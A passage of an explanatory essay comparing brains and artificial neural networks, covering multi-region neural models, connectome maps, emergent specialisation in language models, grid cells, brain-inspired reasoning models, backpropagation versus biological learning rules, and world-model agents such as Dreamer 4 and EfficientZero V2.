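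The woman and the agent both recover, and the agent may find the shorter detour because its mapping program covers every street in the city. The difference between them matters more when the lesson is hard to write down. After a few months, the woman will have a feel for which streets clog up in the rain and will avoid them without thinking, while the agent will have to read a longer file of notes.

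### Models of several regions at once

One way to study interactions between regions is to fit an artificial recurrent network to recordings from all of them together. For two regions, A and B, the model has this form:

A(t + 1) = *f*(W₁A(t) + W₂B(t) + outside input)

B(t + 1) = *f*(W₃B(t) + W₄A(t) + outside input)

A(t) is the list of activity levels of the recorded neurons in region A at time t, and each W is a table of weights. Researchers adjust the weights until the network reproduces the recordings. They then use W₂B(t) to estimate how much of the activity in A came from B, and W₄A(t) for the other direction. *Machine Learning Methods for Studying Latent Neural Activity Dynamics* (Kong, Deng and colleagues, 2026) surveys many variations. Some allow for the time signals take to travel, and others let the connections switch on and off with the animal's state, such as its attention.

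A model can fit recordings well and still be wrong about how brain areas interact, because different weights can reproduce the same recordings. The model in *Identifying interactions across brain areas while accounting for individual-neuron dynamics* (2025), for example, divides each neuron's activity into its own slow changes and effects from other neurons. If the slow part is too flexible, it absorbs the effects from other neurons, and the model misses real interactions between areas. The remedy relies on the reasonable assumption that signals between areas vary faster than the slow changes.

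Another approach looks for a communication subspace, the limited set of activity patterns in one region that help predict activity in another. Suppose two neurons in region A fire at rates a and b, and a neuron in region B responds to a + b. The difference a − b is then private to A, because it can change without affecting B. For example, if a rises by 5 and b falls by 5, the sum stays the same.

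The usual method, reduced-rank regression, predicts the activity of one region's neurons from a small number of weighted sums of the other's. *Reduced-rank regression for neural communication* (Wu and Pillow, 2025) applied it to existing recordings of 111 neurons in the primary visual cortex and 37 in the next visual area. An unrestricted table of weights would have 111 × 37 = 4,107 entries. The standard method predicted new data best with four sums, which take only 4 × (111 + 37) = 592 numbers. With an added penalty on large weights, which helps when data is scarce, the best number was seven, so the estimated number depends partly on the statistical method. Wu and Pillow also consider the name "communication subspace" misleading because the method finds correlations, and a third region may be driving both areas or the signals may run the other way.

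Models still predict neural activity across brain regions with only modest accuracy. *BrainWideBench* (Andre, Mahato and colleagues, 2026) compared models on recordings from 276 regions in 139 mice, which turned a wheel to move a pattern to the centre of a screen. The researchers trained large models on 126 of the mice and then adapted them to the other 13. They tested how well the models predicted the activity of neurons hidden from them, and the last 200 milliseconds of each stretch of activity. On a scale where 1 is perfect prediction, the best scores were 0.19 for hidden neurons and 0.18 for future activity, from different models. The model that was best at inferring the mouse's behaviour did poorly at identifying which part of the brain a neuron was in. These scores understate how good the models are, because spikes are partly random and even a perfect model of the underlying firing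 rates would score well below 1.

No animal in the dataset had probes in every region at once. *Inpainting the Neural Picture* (2025) pools recordings from many animals to infer activity in the regions that weren't recorded in each one. But inferred activity is weaker evidence than measured activity of which regions influenced which.

### Maps of the wiring

In 1979 Francis Crick gave the exact wiring of a cubic millimetre of brain, together with the firing of all its neurons, as an example of an impossible request. The MICrONS project came close in 2025. The team showed videos to a mouse while recording about 75,000 neurons in four visual areas, then cut the same piece of brain, slightly less than a cubic millimetre, into nearly 28,000 slices. Electron microscopes took about six months to photograph the slices, and software traced more than 200,000 cells and half a billion synapses (Bae,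 Baptiste et al., 2025, *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*).

In *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*, Ding, Fahey and colleagues (2025) used activity and wiring data from the same neurons to study which ones connect. They compared pairs joined by a synapse with pairs whose fibres came within 5 micrometres of each other but did not connect. Neurons with similar responses were more likely to connect, both within and between brain areas, including through feedback connections. At this fine scale, what a neuron responded to predicted its connections, but where in the visual field it responded did not. Artificial recurrent networks trained on a simple classification task developed a similar pattern, and removing connections between similar units harmed their performance more than removing random connections.

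The rule that similar neurons tend to connect is based on only 148 sending neurons from one mouse, mainly because people had to correct and extend the automatic tracing of long axons by hand. It is also only a tendency, and researchers would need to know much more to determine what a feedback signal does to the area that receives it.

Researchers have complete wiring maps only for much smaller nervous systems. Janelia Research Campus' *Male CNS Connectome* maps the 166,700 neurons in the brain and nerve cord of one male fruit fly, according to WebWire's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*. Faster methods are being developed for mammals. One of them, Connectome-seq, gives each neuron an RNA "barcode" and reads which barcodes meet at synapses. Technology Networks' *RNA Barcoding Technique Maps Brain Circuits* reports that the method has mapped more than 1,000 neurons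 in the mouse circuit from the pons to the cerebellum, and that its developers hope eventually to map the whole mouse brain.

Even a complete map of the brain's connections would leave much out. An image of a synapse shows that two cells connect and roughly how strongly, but not how the synapse responds to a rapid series of spikes, how dopamine alters it, or how it will change with experience.

### The modelling gap

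Some models already predict neural activity well in situations they were not trained on. *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* describes one that covers the neurons recorded in the MICrONS mouse. Predicting the effect of silencing a region is harder than predicting the response to a new video, because silencing changes the circuit itself and not just its input, so the model has to represent causal relationships correctly. Kong and colleagues say that current methods struggle to distinguish causal influence from the effect of an unseen common source, and to predict how a brain responds to such interventions.

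Researchers cannot yet use recordings and wiring maps to build a model of a mammal's brain that reliably predicts what happens when they alter one region's signals in a way the data did not cover. The model would need to predict the changes in both the animal's behaviour and the activity of other regions. Researchers are even further from predicting how the interactions between regions will change as the animal learns.

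Gaps in scientists' knowledge of how brain regions interact do not show that AI lacks anything. Engineers built programs that translate between languages without knowing how a translator's brain does it. Even if researchers one day modeled a brain circuit perfectly and found nothing like it in any AI system, that alone would not show that AI lacks something important. They would also have to say what the circuit does, show that AI systems cannot do it by other means, and show that human-level AI needs it.

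Published arguments often skip these steps. For example, *Towards Neurocognitive-Inspired Intelligence* (Amiri Golilarz, Al Khatib and Rahimi, 2025) matches weaknesses of AI with features of the brain that might fix them. It matches inflexibility with loops between the cortex and thalamus and with chemicals such as dopamine, and weak reasoning over time with the prefrontal cortex and basal ganglia. But naming a brain region does not provide an algorithm, and AI systems have since learned to do research mathematics without copying any of these structures.

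Luthra claims that most AI models are feed-forward and that the lack of feedback contributes to confident errors. The feed-forward description fits a single pass through a transformer, but it fits less well for an agent that writes a program, runs it, reads the error message and tries again. Luthra's experiment tested whether dividing a language model's internal features by subject makes them more stable. It did not test feedback, so it does not settle whether the claim is right.

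Current AI systems most clearly lack the last element in the definition of interaction structure, the effect on learning. Almost any exchange between brain regions can leave a lasting change in the synapses involved, whereas exchanges in a deployed LLM leave text without changing its weights.

### Is the brain's structure a workaround?

Some people doubt that AI would gain much from the brain's structure even if engineers could copy it. They point out that an artificial network can send signals between almost any of its parts, while brains rely mostly on local wiring because axons take up space and use energy, and signals take time to travel along them. A neuron with 10,000 synapses, each on a different cell, can directly reach only about one in nine million of the brain's neurons. In a transformer, a token can receive information from any earlier token in a single attention step, even one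 a hundred thousand tokens back.

When an artificial network learns, backpropagation computes a separate correction for each parameter, whereas a synapse seems to adjust using only the activity around it and a few chemical signals broadcast to many synapses. If so, much of the brain's structure may exist to work around problems that artificial networks do not have.

The argument is persuasive for structures that save wiring. Linking every pair of 200 cortical areas directly would take 19,900 connections, but linking each area to a central relay takes only 200. If that is part of what the thalamus is for, a transformer already has a substitute in the residual stream, which every layer can read. Cook and colleagues' results also fit this view. Their network formed consistent pathways only when training penalized the use of larger experts. To make the pathways work without help from other experts,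 they randomly switched off little-used experts during training, which lowered accuracy from 98% to about 86%. On these small tasks, brain-like pathways saved computation but did not improve accuracy.

The argument is much weaker for the hippocampus, which seems to let the brain store something new immediately without overwriting what the cortex has already stored. In any network that keeps many memories in the same connections, new memories can overwrite old ones, however freely the network's parts communicate. Similarly, the basal ganglia help choose between actions that a body can't perform at the same time, and an AI system that controls a single van has to make the same kind of choice. AI needs some way to do these jobs, but it doesn't have to do them the way the brain does.

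Artificial networks also have limits on how their parts communicate. Later layers cannot send information to earlier ones until the next token. Large models run on many chips, and moving data between them takes time and energy. Engineers use mixture-of-experts routing largely because running the whole network for every token would take too much computation. The brain's ways of economizing on communication could therefore become more useful as AI systems grow, even if they began as workarounds.

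## Does brain-like organisation have to be designed in?

Nearly every healthy human brain divides its work in the same broad way, with separate networks for language, formal reasoning such as mathematics, thinking about other people, and predicting how physical objects behave. Human-level AI may need a similar division. One hypothesis is that engineers would have to build the specialised parts and the links between them, because training would not produce them. The other is that training produces whatever organisation the tasks require, so a large network that learns enough different tasks will divide itself into specialised parts. If the second hypothesis is right, present methods are more likely to scale.

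Human intelligence doesn't seem to need two hemispheres, or to need each function in its usual place. Surgeons sometimes remove one hemisphere of a young child's brain to treat epilepsy. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2019 study of adults with a single hemisphere as evidence that people can develop close to normal cognitive function with only one. Most people process language mainly in the left hemisphere, but some use the right with no apparent loss of ability. Intelligence may still need specialisation, because one hemisphere can hold several specialised networks. These cases don't show which of the two hypotheses is right, since a growing brain has both genetic instructions and years of experience.

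### Specialised neurons in language models

LLMs allow a cleaner test, because engineers know what they built in and can observe every unit. Han and colleagues studied six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. None was a mixture-of-experts model, so nothing in the design reserved particular units for particular subjects. They used 46 tasks in four domains, each corresponding to a network in the human brain. The domains were language (such as making verbs agree with their subjects), formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and short computer programs), physical reasoning (such as whether an object floats) and social reasoning (such as how someone feels after losing a competition).

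To find the neurons that matter for a task, they used a method called attribution patching. It starts with two nearly identical prompts that need different answers. "The keys on the table" should continue with "are", and "The key on the table" with "is". For each neuron, meaning an ordinary unit in one of the model's layers, the researchers calculate a score:

score = (activation on the first prompt − activation on the second) × slope

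The slope is how much the model's preference for "are" over "is" would change if the neuron's activation rose slightly. A neuron with activations of 3 and 1 and a slope of 0.2 scores (3 − 1) × 0.2 = 0.4. A neuron with the same activations but a slope of zero scores zero, because it responds to the plural without affecting the verb. The score approximates the effect of replacing the neuron's first activation with its second, so the researchers don't have to run that experiment separately on each of the 1.3 to 2.5 million neurons in a model.

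Han and colleagues listed the top 0.1% of neurons for each task. They measured the overlap between each pair of lists by dividing the number of neurons on both lists by the number on at least one. The overlap averaged 12.9% for two tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for two tasks in different domains. If each list had 2,000 neurons, two tasks in the same domain would share about 457 of them, and two tasks in different domains about 117. When a program sorted the tasks into four groups by overlap alone, the groups largely matched the four domains. Sorting the tasks by similarity of wording or meaning gave a much worse match, so shared vocabulary cannot be the whole explanation.

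The researchers then tested whether these neurons affect performance. They took the top neurons for one task and, while the model did a second task, replaced those neurons' activations with the values from the alternative version of the second task. This kind of interference is called ablation. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks belonged to the same domain, and by 2.5 points when they did not.

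| Domain of the ablated neurons | Number of tasks | Accuracy lost on other tasks in the domain (points) | Accuracy lost on tasks in other domains (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 7.9 | 2.0 |

In one demonstration, a model had to explain how a rubber band changes after several days in a hot car. Switching off its language neurons caused grammatical mistakes but left the physics correct, while switching off its physical-reasoning neurons caused mistakes in the physics but not the grammar.

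### How sharp the division is

The division is less sharp than these averages suggest. When the researchers extended each list from the top 0.1% of neurons to the top 5%, the overlap was 14.1% within domains and 10.2% across them, a ratio of only 1.4. Longer lists overlap more by chance, but ablation also suggested a less sharp division. In the one model they tested at this level, ablating the top 5% lowered performance by 43 points on tasks in the same domain and by nearly 17 on the others. A small set of neurons seems to be highly specialised, while many more contribute to several domains.

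The size of the damage also depends on the method of ablation. Using values from the alternative prompt pushes the model towards a wrong answer, which is harsher than removing information. In the same model, the researchers also replaced each neuron's activation with its average. With this method, ablating formal-reasoning neurons lowered scores on other formal tasks by 8.0 points instead of 32.9, and the corresponding drop for physical reasoning was 1.8 points instead of 14.9. Scores still fell more on tasks in the same domain than on others, but a two-point drop is much milder than the effects of a serious brain injury. For social reasoning, this difference between domains was not statistically significant in the main experiment.

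Han and colleagues also measured overlap in GPT-2, an early language model with only 124 million parameters. A model had to answer both versions of an item correctly to get it right, so guessing would score 25%. GPT-2 scored 77% on language but between 3% and 9% on the three kinds of reasoning. Its overlap within domains was 2.7 times its overlap across them, compared with 3.5 to 5.9 times in the larger models. Without the language tasks, GPT-2's ratio fell to 1.6. The researchers conclude that the organisation depends on whether a model can do the tasks.

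The comparison makes it unlikely that the prompts alone create the pattern, but it is weaker evidence of a link between organisation and ability. Attribution patching identifies neurons that push the model towards the right answer, and GPT-2 mostly gave the same answer to both versions of a question, so there was little for the method to find. GPT-2 is also hundreds of times smaller than the other models and was trained differently.

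### Specialised parts and the signals between them

Brains may specialise to save energy, because fewer neurons then have to be active for any one task. This cannot explain specialisation in LLMs, since their training does not penalise active neurons. Han and colleagues suggest the cause is interference. If the same neurons handled grammar and arithmetic, a training step that improved one could damage the other, and signals for the two could get mixed up when a problem needed both.

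This supports the idea that training can produce specialisation without anyone designing it in. The researchers compare the result to wings, which evolved separately in bats and birds. But LLMs are less independent of brains than that, because they learned from text written by people whose brains already had these divisions. The match with the brain is also partly an assumption, because researchers have not yet used brain scans to check which brain networks many of the 46 tasks engage.

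Han and colleagues identify which neurons each task uses, but leave the question of how the specialised groups exchange information to future work. The important neurons for all four domains lie mostly in the same middle and late layers, with some language neurons in the early layers. An LLM can have something like the brain's specialisation without the feedback loops, gating or lasting changes that connect brain regions. The study also did not test whether a model with less specialisation would perform worse.

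### Pathways that formed only under pressure

Cook and colleagues came closer to studying how parts work together. Their small model formed consistent pathways only when training penalised the use of larger networks and eased that penalty for unsolved tasks. They also required a pathway to be self-sufficient, so that the model would keep working without the networks outside it. The basic model failed this test. Its accuracy fell from 98% to about 16% when the researchers blocked every network that supplied less than 2.5% of its layer's output. When networks had been randomly switched off during training, blocking the little-used ones lowered accuracy by only about 11 points.

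Under these conditions, the model behaved like a brain in some ways the researchers had not specified. It used larger networks for harder tasks. When the researchers disabled the largest network in each layer, the model still did simple tasks well but became much less accurate on difficult ones, as happens to people with damage to the brain network that supports demanding reasoning. Difficult tasks also shifted to larger networks early in training, then gradually shifted back to smaller ones. Similarly, animals need the cortex to learn some skills that simpler brain regions can later perform.

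Pathways did not form by default, but this doesn't necessarily contradict the results from LLMs, because the two studies measured different things. Cook and colleagues tested whether separately trained copies used their networks in the same way. The basic model had no extra penalty for using a large network instead of a small one, so nothing in training pushed the copies to use the large one in the same situations. Each copy could still have had its own specialised neurons.

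The experiment suggests a position between the two hypotheses. Training on the tasks alone did not produce self-sufficient pathways, but adding a general penalty and some random disruption did, without anyone assigning tasks to pathways. If AI turned out to need such pathways, engineers might only have to change the training objective. The experiment cannot show whether this would work for the brain's loops, because signals in the model only move forward.

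### Grid cells as a test

A stronger version of the second hypothesis predicts that a network trained on an animal's tasks will develop the same kinds of cells as the animal's brain. Much of the debate has been about grid cells, neurons in the entorhinal cortex. Each one fires when the animal is at any of many places in a room, which form a regular hexagonal pattern across the floor. Grid cells come in groups called modules, each with its own spacing. They help with path integration, keeping track of position by adding up one's own movements.

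Such a code is useful because it needs few cells and the same simple rule updates it everywhere. In a corridor with 12 positions, numbered 0 to 11, one cell for each position would take 12 cells. Two modules can do the same job with seven cells if one has three and repeats every three steps, and the other has four and repeats every four. If the cells in each module are also numbered from 0, position 7 activates cell 1 in the first module and cell 3 in the second, a combination that no other position shares. A step forward activates the next cell in each module, or cell 0 if the last cell was active. Position 8 therefore activates cell 2 in the first module and cell 0 in the second.

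Several groups reported that artificial networks developed grid-like units when trained on path integration. Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, trained more than 11,000 networks to track their position in a simulated square room 2.2 metres wide. Most succeeded, with errors below 10 centimetres. Few developed grid-like units, even though the researchers counted any network with at least one and focused on settings close to those that had produced grid cells before.

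Whether grid-like units appeared depended on how the networks' output had to represent position. They appeared only when each output unit responded most strongly at one spot and was suppressed in a ring around it. The output units stand for place cells, neurons in the hippocampus that fire at particular locations, but real place cells have no such ring. No grids appeared when the output was plain coordinates. They also disappeared when the output units responded at several spots and over areas of different sizes, as real place cells do, although these networks tracked position just as accurately. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that earlier researchers had in effect built the grid pattern into the training target.

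Others disputed this, and the two sides exchanged several rebuttals. Dorrell and Whittington (2026) review the dispute in *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*. They agree that the unrealistic place cells are a serious problem, but they don't think the need for precise settings is, because the brain could use those settings. They conclude that networks reliably learn grid cells when they have to track position, represent it accurately and obey biological limits, mainly that activity cannot be negative and has to stay low. A shortage of neurons matters too, because when there are plenty, the best solution is to give each place its own cell. Researchers still don't know exactly which constraints are necessary.

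Even when grid-like units appear, they may not do the same job as grid cells in the brain. In standard recurrent networks, units with striped patterns of activity seem to track position, and the network can work without its grid-like units. In the brain, grid cells appear to track position. *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells* (Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues, 2023) suggests that biological grid cells probably have a different origin from those in trained networks.

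This is good evidence that a task alone does not determine which parts a network develops. It also counts against the idea that AI needs the brain's parts, because thousands of networks tracked their position accurately without grid cells. The brain may have grid cells because it has to work with few neurons and little energy, limits that an engineer with a large computer may not face.

### A model designed after the brain

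The most direct way to test whether brain-like organisation helps is to build it in and then take it out again. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, designed a small network on the principle that higher areas of the cortex work more slowly than lower ones and guide them through feedback. It has 27 million parameters and two modules, each with an internal state that it updates repeatedly:

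fast state ← *L*(fast state, slow state, puzzle)

slow state ← *H*(slow state, fast state)

*L* runs several times while *H*'s state stays fixed. *H* then runs once and gives *L* a new context. Wang and colleagues intended *H* to plan and *L* to work out the details. After a few of these cycles, the model produces an answer. An outer loop can then run both modules again from the states they have reached to improve the answer, up to 16 times.

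The model learned from about 1,000 examples of each type of puzzle, without any pre-training on text. It scored 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. OpenAI's o3-mini-high scored 34.5% and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 scored 21.2%. The model also solved very hard Sudoku puzzles almost perfectly, but it needed 3.8 million training examples to do so.

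Training also gave the model a feature found in the mouse cortex. Activity in higher areas of the mouse cortex varies in about 2.25 times as many independent ways as activity in lower areas. In the trained model, the slow module's activity varied in about three times as many independent ways as the fast module's, while an untrained copy showed no such difference. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this correlation does not show that the difference helps the model reason.

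ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports an independent test of the model, which scored 32% on hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize considered the first score impressive for the model's size. The testers then replaced the two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size and left everything else unchanged. The transformer scored within about 5 points of the original, and the original's greater use of computation may explain part of that gap.

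The outer loop mattered much more. Allowing one round of refinement raised the score by 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled it. Most of the benefit came from using the loop in training. A model trained with 16 passes scored over 15 points higher than one trained with a single pass, even when both answered in a single pass.

The comparison with LLMs was also uneven. The model could attempt only puzzles whose worked examples had been part of its training, whereas an LLM can read a new puzzle and try to solve it. When the testers removed all the other puzzles from the training set, the score fell only from 41% to 31%, so most of the performance came from fitting those particular puzzles.

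### Smaller models without the hierarchy

In *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) removed the hierarchy and built the Tiny Recursive Model, which uses one two-layer network for both jobs. Jolicoeur-Martineau explains the model's two states without reference to the brain. One holds the current answer and the other holds the working that led to it, so the model needs both to make progress. With 7 million parameters, it scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, compared with 40% and 5% for the Hierarchical Reasoning Model. ARC Prize gave the work first place in its 2025 paper awards.

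Experiments on hard Sudoku puzzles, with 1,000 training examples, show which changes helped:

| Model | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Hierarchical Reasoning Model | 55.0% |
| Tiny Recursive Model | 87.4% |
| The same, with separate networks for the two jobs | 82.4% |
| The same, with the Hierarchical Reasoning Model's shortcut in training | 56.5% |

The shortcut was to calculate corrections during training using only the last step of each module. Wang and colleagues chose it partly because they thought a brain was unlikely to trace an error back through a long series of steps. Jolicoeur-Martineau traced errors back through a full cycle, and accuracy rose from 56.5% to 87.4%, a far larger gain than merging the two networks gave.

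It is less clear how much of the Tiny Recursive Model's own score comes from its design. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues, 2025) points out that extra computation at test time and puzzle-specific information may also contribute.

The case for recurrence, which means running the same network repeatedly on its own output, is stronger. *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025) notes that later analyses attribute much of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model's success to recurrence. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) compared that model with other designs over 16 steps of refinement. Recurrent transformers without a hierarchy also improved steadily, while a plain transformer still had more than 30 cells wrong at the end.

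Brains also use recurrence, so Wang and colleagues were right about one of their principles. But engineers had to design recurrence into networks. Training can specialise the units a network already has, but it cannot add a signal route that the design leaves out, such as feedback between a transformer's layers within a single pass. It also cannot make a model learn lastingly from experience if the software keeps the parameters fixed during use.

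## How brains and neural networks learn

Brains and artificial neural networks both learn by changing their connections. They differ in how they determine which connections to change, how much they learn from simulated experience, what counts as success, and how they keep new memories from overwriting old ones. People who think AI is missing a major discovery often look for it in one of these four areas.

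### Errors that travel backwards

A network with many layers has to work out how much each connection contributed to a mistake. Backpropagation starts with the error at the output and sends it back through the same weights that carried the signal forwards:

error at a unit = slope of *f* × sum of (outgoing weight × error at the unit it leads to)

change in a weight = step size × activity of the sending unit × error at the receiving unit

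Suppose an input of 1 passes through a weight of 0.5 to a middle unit, then through a weight of 2 to an output unit. If *f* leaves positive numbers unchanged, the middle unit's activity is 0.5 and the output is 1. If the right answer is 2, the error at the output is 1 and the error at the middle unit is 2 × 1 = 2. With a step size of 0.1, the first weight rises to 0.7 and the second to 2.05. The same input now gives 1.435, which is closer to 2.

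Correcting the first weight required the value of the second. A computer can look that value up, but a synapse carries spikes in only one direction. *Deep Learning without Weight Symmetry* explains that a brain would need a return connection of equal strength for every forward connection, a pattern neuroscientists do not observe. *The neural coding framework for learning generative models* lists other problems. Each neuron would need access to the slope of its own response and would have to wait for later layers to finish computing their errors. Backpropagation's errors also change only the weights, whereas feedback in the brain changes the activity of the cells it reaches.

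Some of these requirements are less strict than they look. In *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning* (2016), Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues sent errors back through fixed random weights, and their networks still learned. If the return weight in the example were 0.7 instead of 2, the error at the middle unit would be 0.7 and the first weight would rise to 0.57. The output would still improve, to 1.17, but by a smaller step. A random return weight can also have the wrong sign, but the forward weights gradually adjust until the returning errors become useful. A method described in University of Bern's *Novel learning mechanism for brain-inspired networks* (2026) uses random fluctuations in activity to align distant synapses that never communicate directly.

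Predictive coding offers a different solution. In one version, each layer predicts the activity of the next, and the network changes its activity before it changes its weights. In the example, training would hold the input at 1 and the output at the right answer, 2. The middle unit's activity would then settle at 0.9, which minimizes the total squared mismatch. The mismatch at the middle unit is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, and the mismatch at the output is 2 − 2 × 0.9 = 0.2. Each weight changes in proportion to the mismatch at its receiving end times the activity at its sending end, so a synapse needs only nearby information. However, the network's activity has to settle before every weight update.

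Neurons may also keep errors separate from ordinary signals by receiving the two on different dendrites, an idea that *Towards deep learning with segregated dendrites* develops. In *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025) looked for such errors in living mice. They rewarded the mice for controlling the activity of two small groups of neighbouring neurons, with four or five cells in each, and reported teaching signals in the dendrites that were tailored to individual neurons. A dopamine signal broadcast to many neurons could not be tailored in this way. But other learning methods besides backpropagation also use neuron-specific signals, so the experiment doesn't show which rule the brain follows.

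*‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits* (Max, Jaras and colleagues, 2026) presents a model of several cortical areas that carries out backpropagation, with some pyramidal cells representing the world and others representing errors. The model shows that a cortex-like circuit could learn this way. According to *Thalamocortical contribution to flexible learning in neural systems*, networks trained by backpropagation also develop internal representations comparable to those in the visual cortex of primates. However, a different learning rule might produce similar representations.

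Even if the brain uses a rule other than backpropagation, that rule may be a workaround for the limits of its cells, like some of the brain's structure. On the forum LessWrong, a critic of Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who draws heavily on neuroscience, argues that the biological alternatives are designed for noisy, imprecise cells that can communicate only locally, limits that graphics chips do not have. Many of the alternatives need repeated passes or extra networks, or work less well as networks grow, and none matches backpropagation on the largest models. Researchers have also tried hard to improve on Adam, the standard method for turning slopes into weight changes, but it is still widely used after more than a decade.

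Simple local rules can do well on small problems. In October 2026 MIT researchers described randomly connected units that organised themselves into circuits for classifying images, partly by strengthening connections between units that were active together. Dvořák reports in *Mozek se organizuje sám, vědci proto učí stejnému principu i umělou inteligenci* that these circuits performed about as well as conventionally trained networks. Training an LLM is a much larger problem. Backpropagation is probably the better method for computers when the data is fixed and the goal is a low error. Most of these comparisons do not test whether it is the best way to learn from a continuous stream of experience.

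### Learning by imagined trial

A driver can imagine braking on ice without doing it. A program can do something similar with a world model, a learned internal model that predicts what will happen, so that it can try actions in imagination. The part that chooses actions is called a policy:

policy: situation → action

world model: situation + action → next situation

*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) uses the term "world model" more broadly, for any learned representation of an environment that supports understanding, prediction or decisions. A program can use its world model to plan just before it acts, or to generate imaginary experience to train its policy on.

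Dreamer 4, from Google DeepMind, trains its policy in imagination. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, gave it 2,541 hours of recorded play of Minecraft, a game in which players dig up materials and make tools. The recordings included the players' mouse and keyboard actions. Training had three stages:

1. A network learned to compress the video and predict how it would continue after each action.
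2. The same network learned to imitate the players' actions and predict rewards for 20 tasks, such as collecting wood.
3. The policy practised inside the model's predictions. Reinforcement learning made successful imagined actions more likely, while a penalty kept the policy reasonably close to human play.

The agent never played the real game during training. The researchers tested it in 1,000 new worlds for an hour each, prompting it with one subtask after another on the way to a diamond. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of worlds and an iron pickaxe in 29%, but found a diamond in only 0.7%. An experienced player takes about 20 minutes to find one. A version of Google's Gemma 3 model, trained to imitate the same recordings, made an iron pickaxe in 11% of worlds. OpenAI's earlier VPT agent learned from 100 times as much video but rarely got beyond making sticks.

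Dreamer 4 learned most of its predictions from video alone. When the researchers removed the action labels from all but 100 hours, it kept 85% of the benefit of full labelling on one measure of how accurately it predicted the effects of actions, and all of the benefit on another. This matters because most video doesn't come with a record of every movement. The model's main weakness is that it remembers only 9.6 seconds, so it can lose track of anything out of sight for longer. It can also learn about the game only from its recordings. Its predecessor, DreamerV3, explored by itself and found diamonds within 100 million steps without human examples, according to *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023).

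EfficientZero V2 simulates possible futures both to plan its actions and to learn. It turns each screen into a compact list of numbers and predicts how the list will change and what reward will follow. Suppose it predicts that one action will earn 1 point now and lead to a position worth 2, while another will earn nothing but lead to a position worth 5. If future points count for 90% as much as present ones, the first action is worth 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8 and the second is worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. The program samples several actions, explores the most promising ones further, and trains its policy to be more likely to choose the best one. It also reanalyzes old experience with its latest model, so it can learn from the same real game several times.

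Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *EfficientZero V2*, tested it on 26 Atari video games with about two hours of play for each. The usual measure sets random play at 0 and a human player at 1:

normalised score = (program − random play) ÷ (person − random play)

The median was 1.286, but a few very large wins raised the mean to 2.428. People still scored higher on 11 games: *Alien*, *Amidar*, *Battle Zone*, *Chopper Command*, *Freeway*, *Frostbite*, *Hero*, *Kangaroo*, *Ms. Pac-Man*, *Private Eye* and *Seaquest*.

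| Game | Random play | Person | EfficientZero V2 | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Breakout* | 1.7 | 30.5 | 400.1 | 13.8 |
| *Asterix* | 210 | 8,503 | 61,810 | 7.4 |
| *Ms. Pac-Man* | 307 | 6,952 | 2,251 | 0.29 |
| *Seaquest* | 68 | 42,055 | 1,974 | 0.05 |
| *Private Eye* | 25 | 69,571 | 100 | 0.001 |

The program does best in games where quick reactions earn frequent points. Most of the games it loses involve mazes, patient timing or long sequences of actions before any reward. In *Private Eye*, the player is a detective who has to find clues and return stolen objects. A person already knows what a detective does, but a program that rarely finds a reward has little to learn from, however well it plans.

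Newer systems have not closed these gaps. *NASDAQ* (2026) reports that its method scored 1,183 points on *Alien* with the same amount of play, compared with 7,128 for the human player. In *AtariBench* (2026), programs trained on one game at a time came first in 14 of 16 games against general models that can read images, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro, though only the programs had practised.

Learning in imagination reduces the need for real experience but uses more computing power. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) reports that training DreamerV3 on one Atari game took 4 to 4.5 hours on a single graphics card. DIAMOND, another system with a world model, took about six days. Byrnes argues that imagined experience should count in comparisons with people. If a chess program needed only 100 real games but played 40 million in imagination, he would still consider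 the 40 million important. A person who replays a chess game in their head has to stop paying attention to something else, so imagination does not multiply human experience in the same way. This is a good reason to report the amounts of both real and imagined experience, although a company with plenty of computers but few real examples will care mainly about the amount of real experience.

### World models in LLM training

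LLMs probably have world models of a kind. Zhu points out that predicting the next word of a story or an error message often requires predicting the consequences of an action. Written reasoning may also let a model use this knowledge to compare plans. But Byrnes's critic says that standard LLM training has nothing like Dreamer's practice in imagination. When a model learns to program, for example, it runs real code and receives a reward if the tests pass. One reply is that running code takes little compute and gives exact results, so imagining the run would only add mistakes. That reply doesn't extend to negotiations or laboratory experiments.

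*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, comes closer to Dreamer's method. The team trained LLMs on more than 10 million recorded interactions to predict the responses of seven kinds of computer environment, including search engines, command lines and phone apps. Other models then practised in these simulated environments. One learned to search with a simulated search engine set in a fictional world, so that it could not already know the answers. Its score on a test of real web searches rose from 34.0% to 50.3%, compared with 45.6% after practice with a live search engine.

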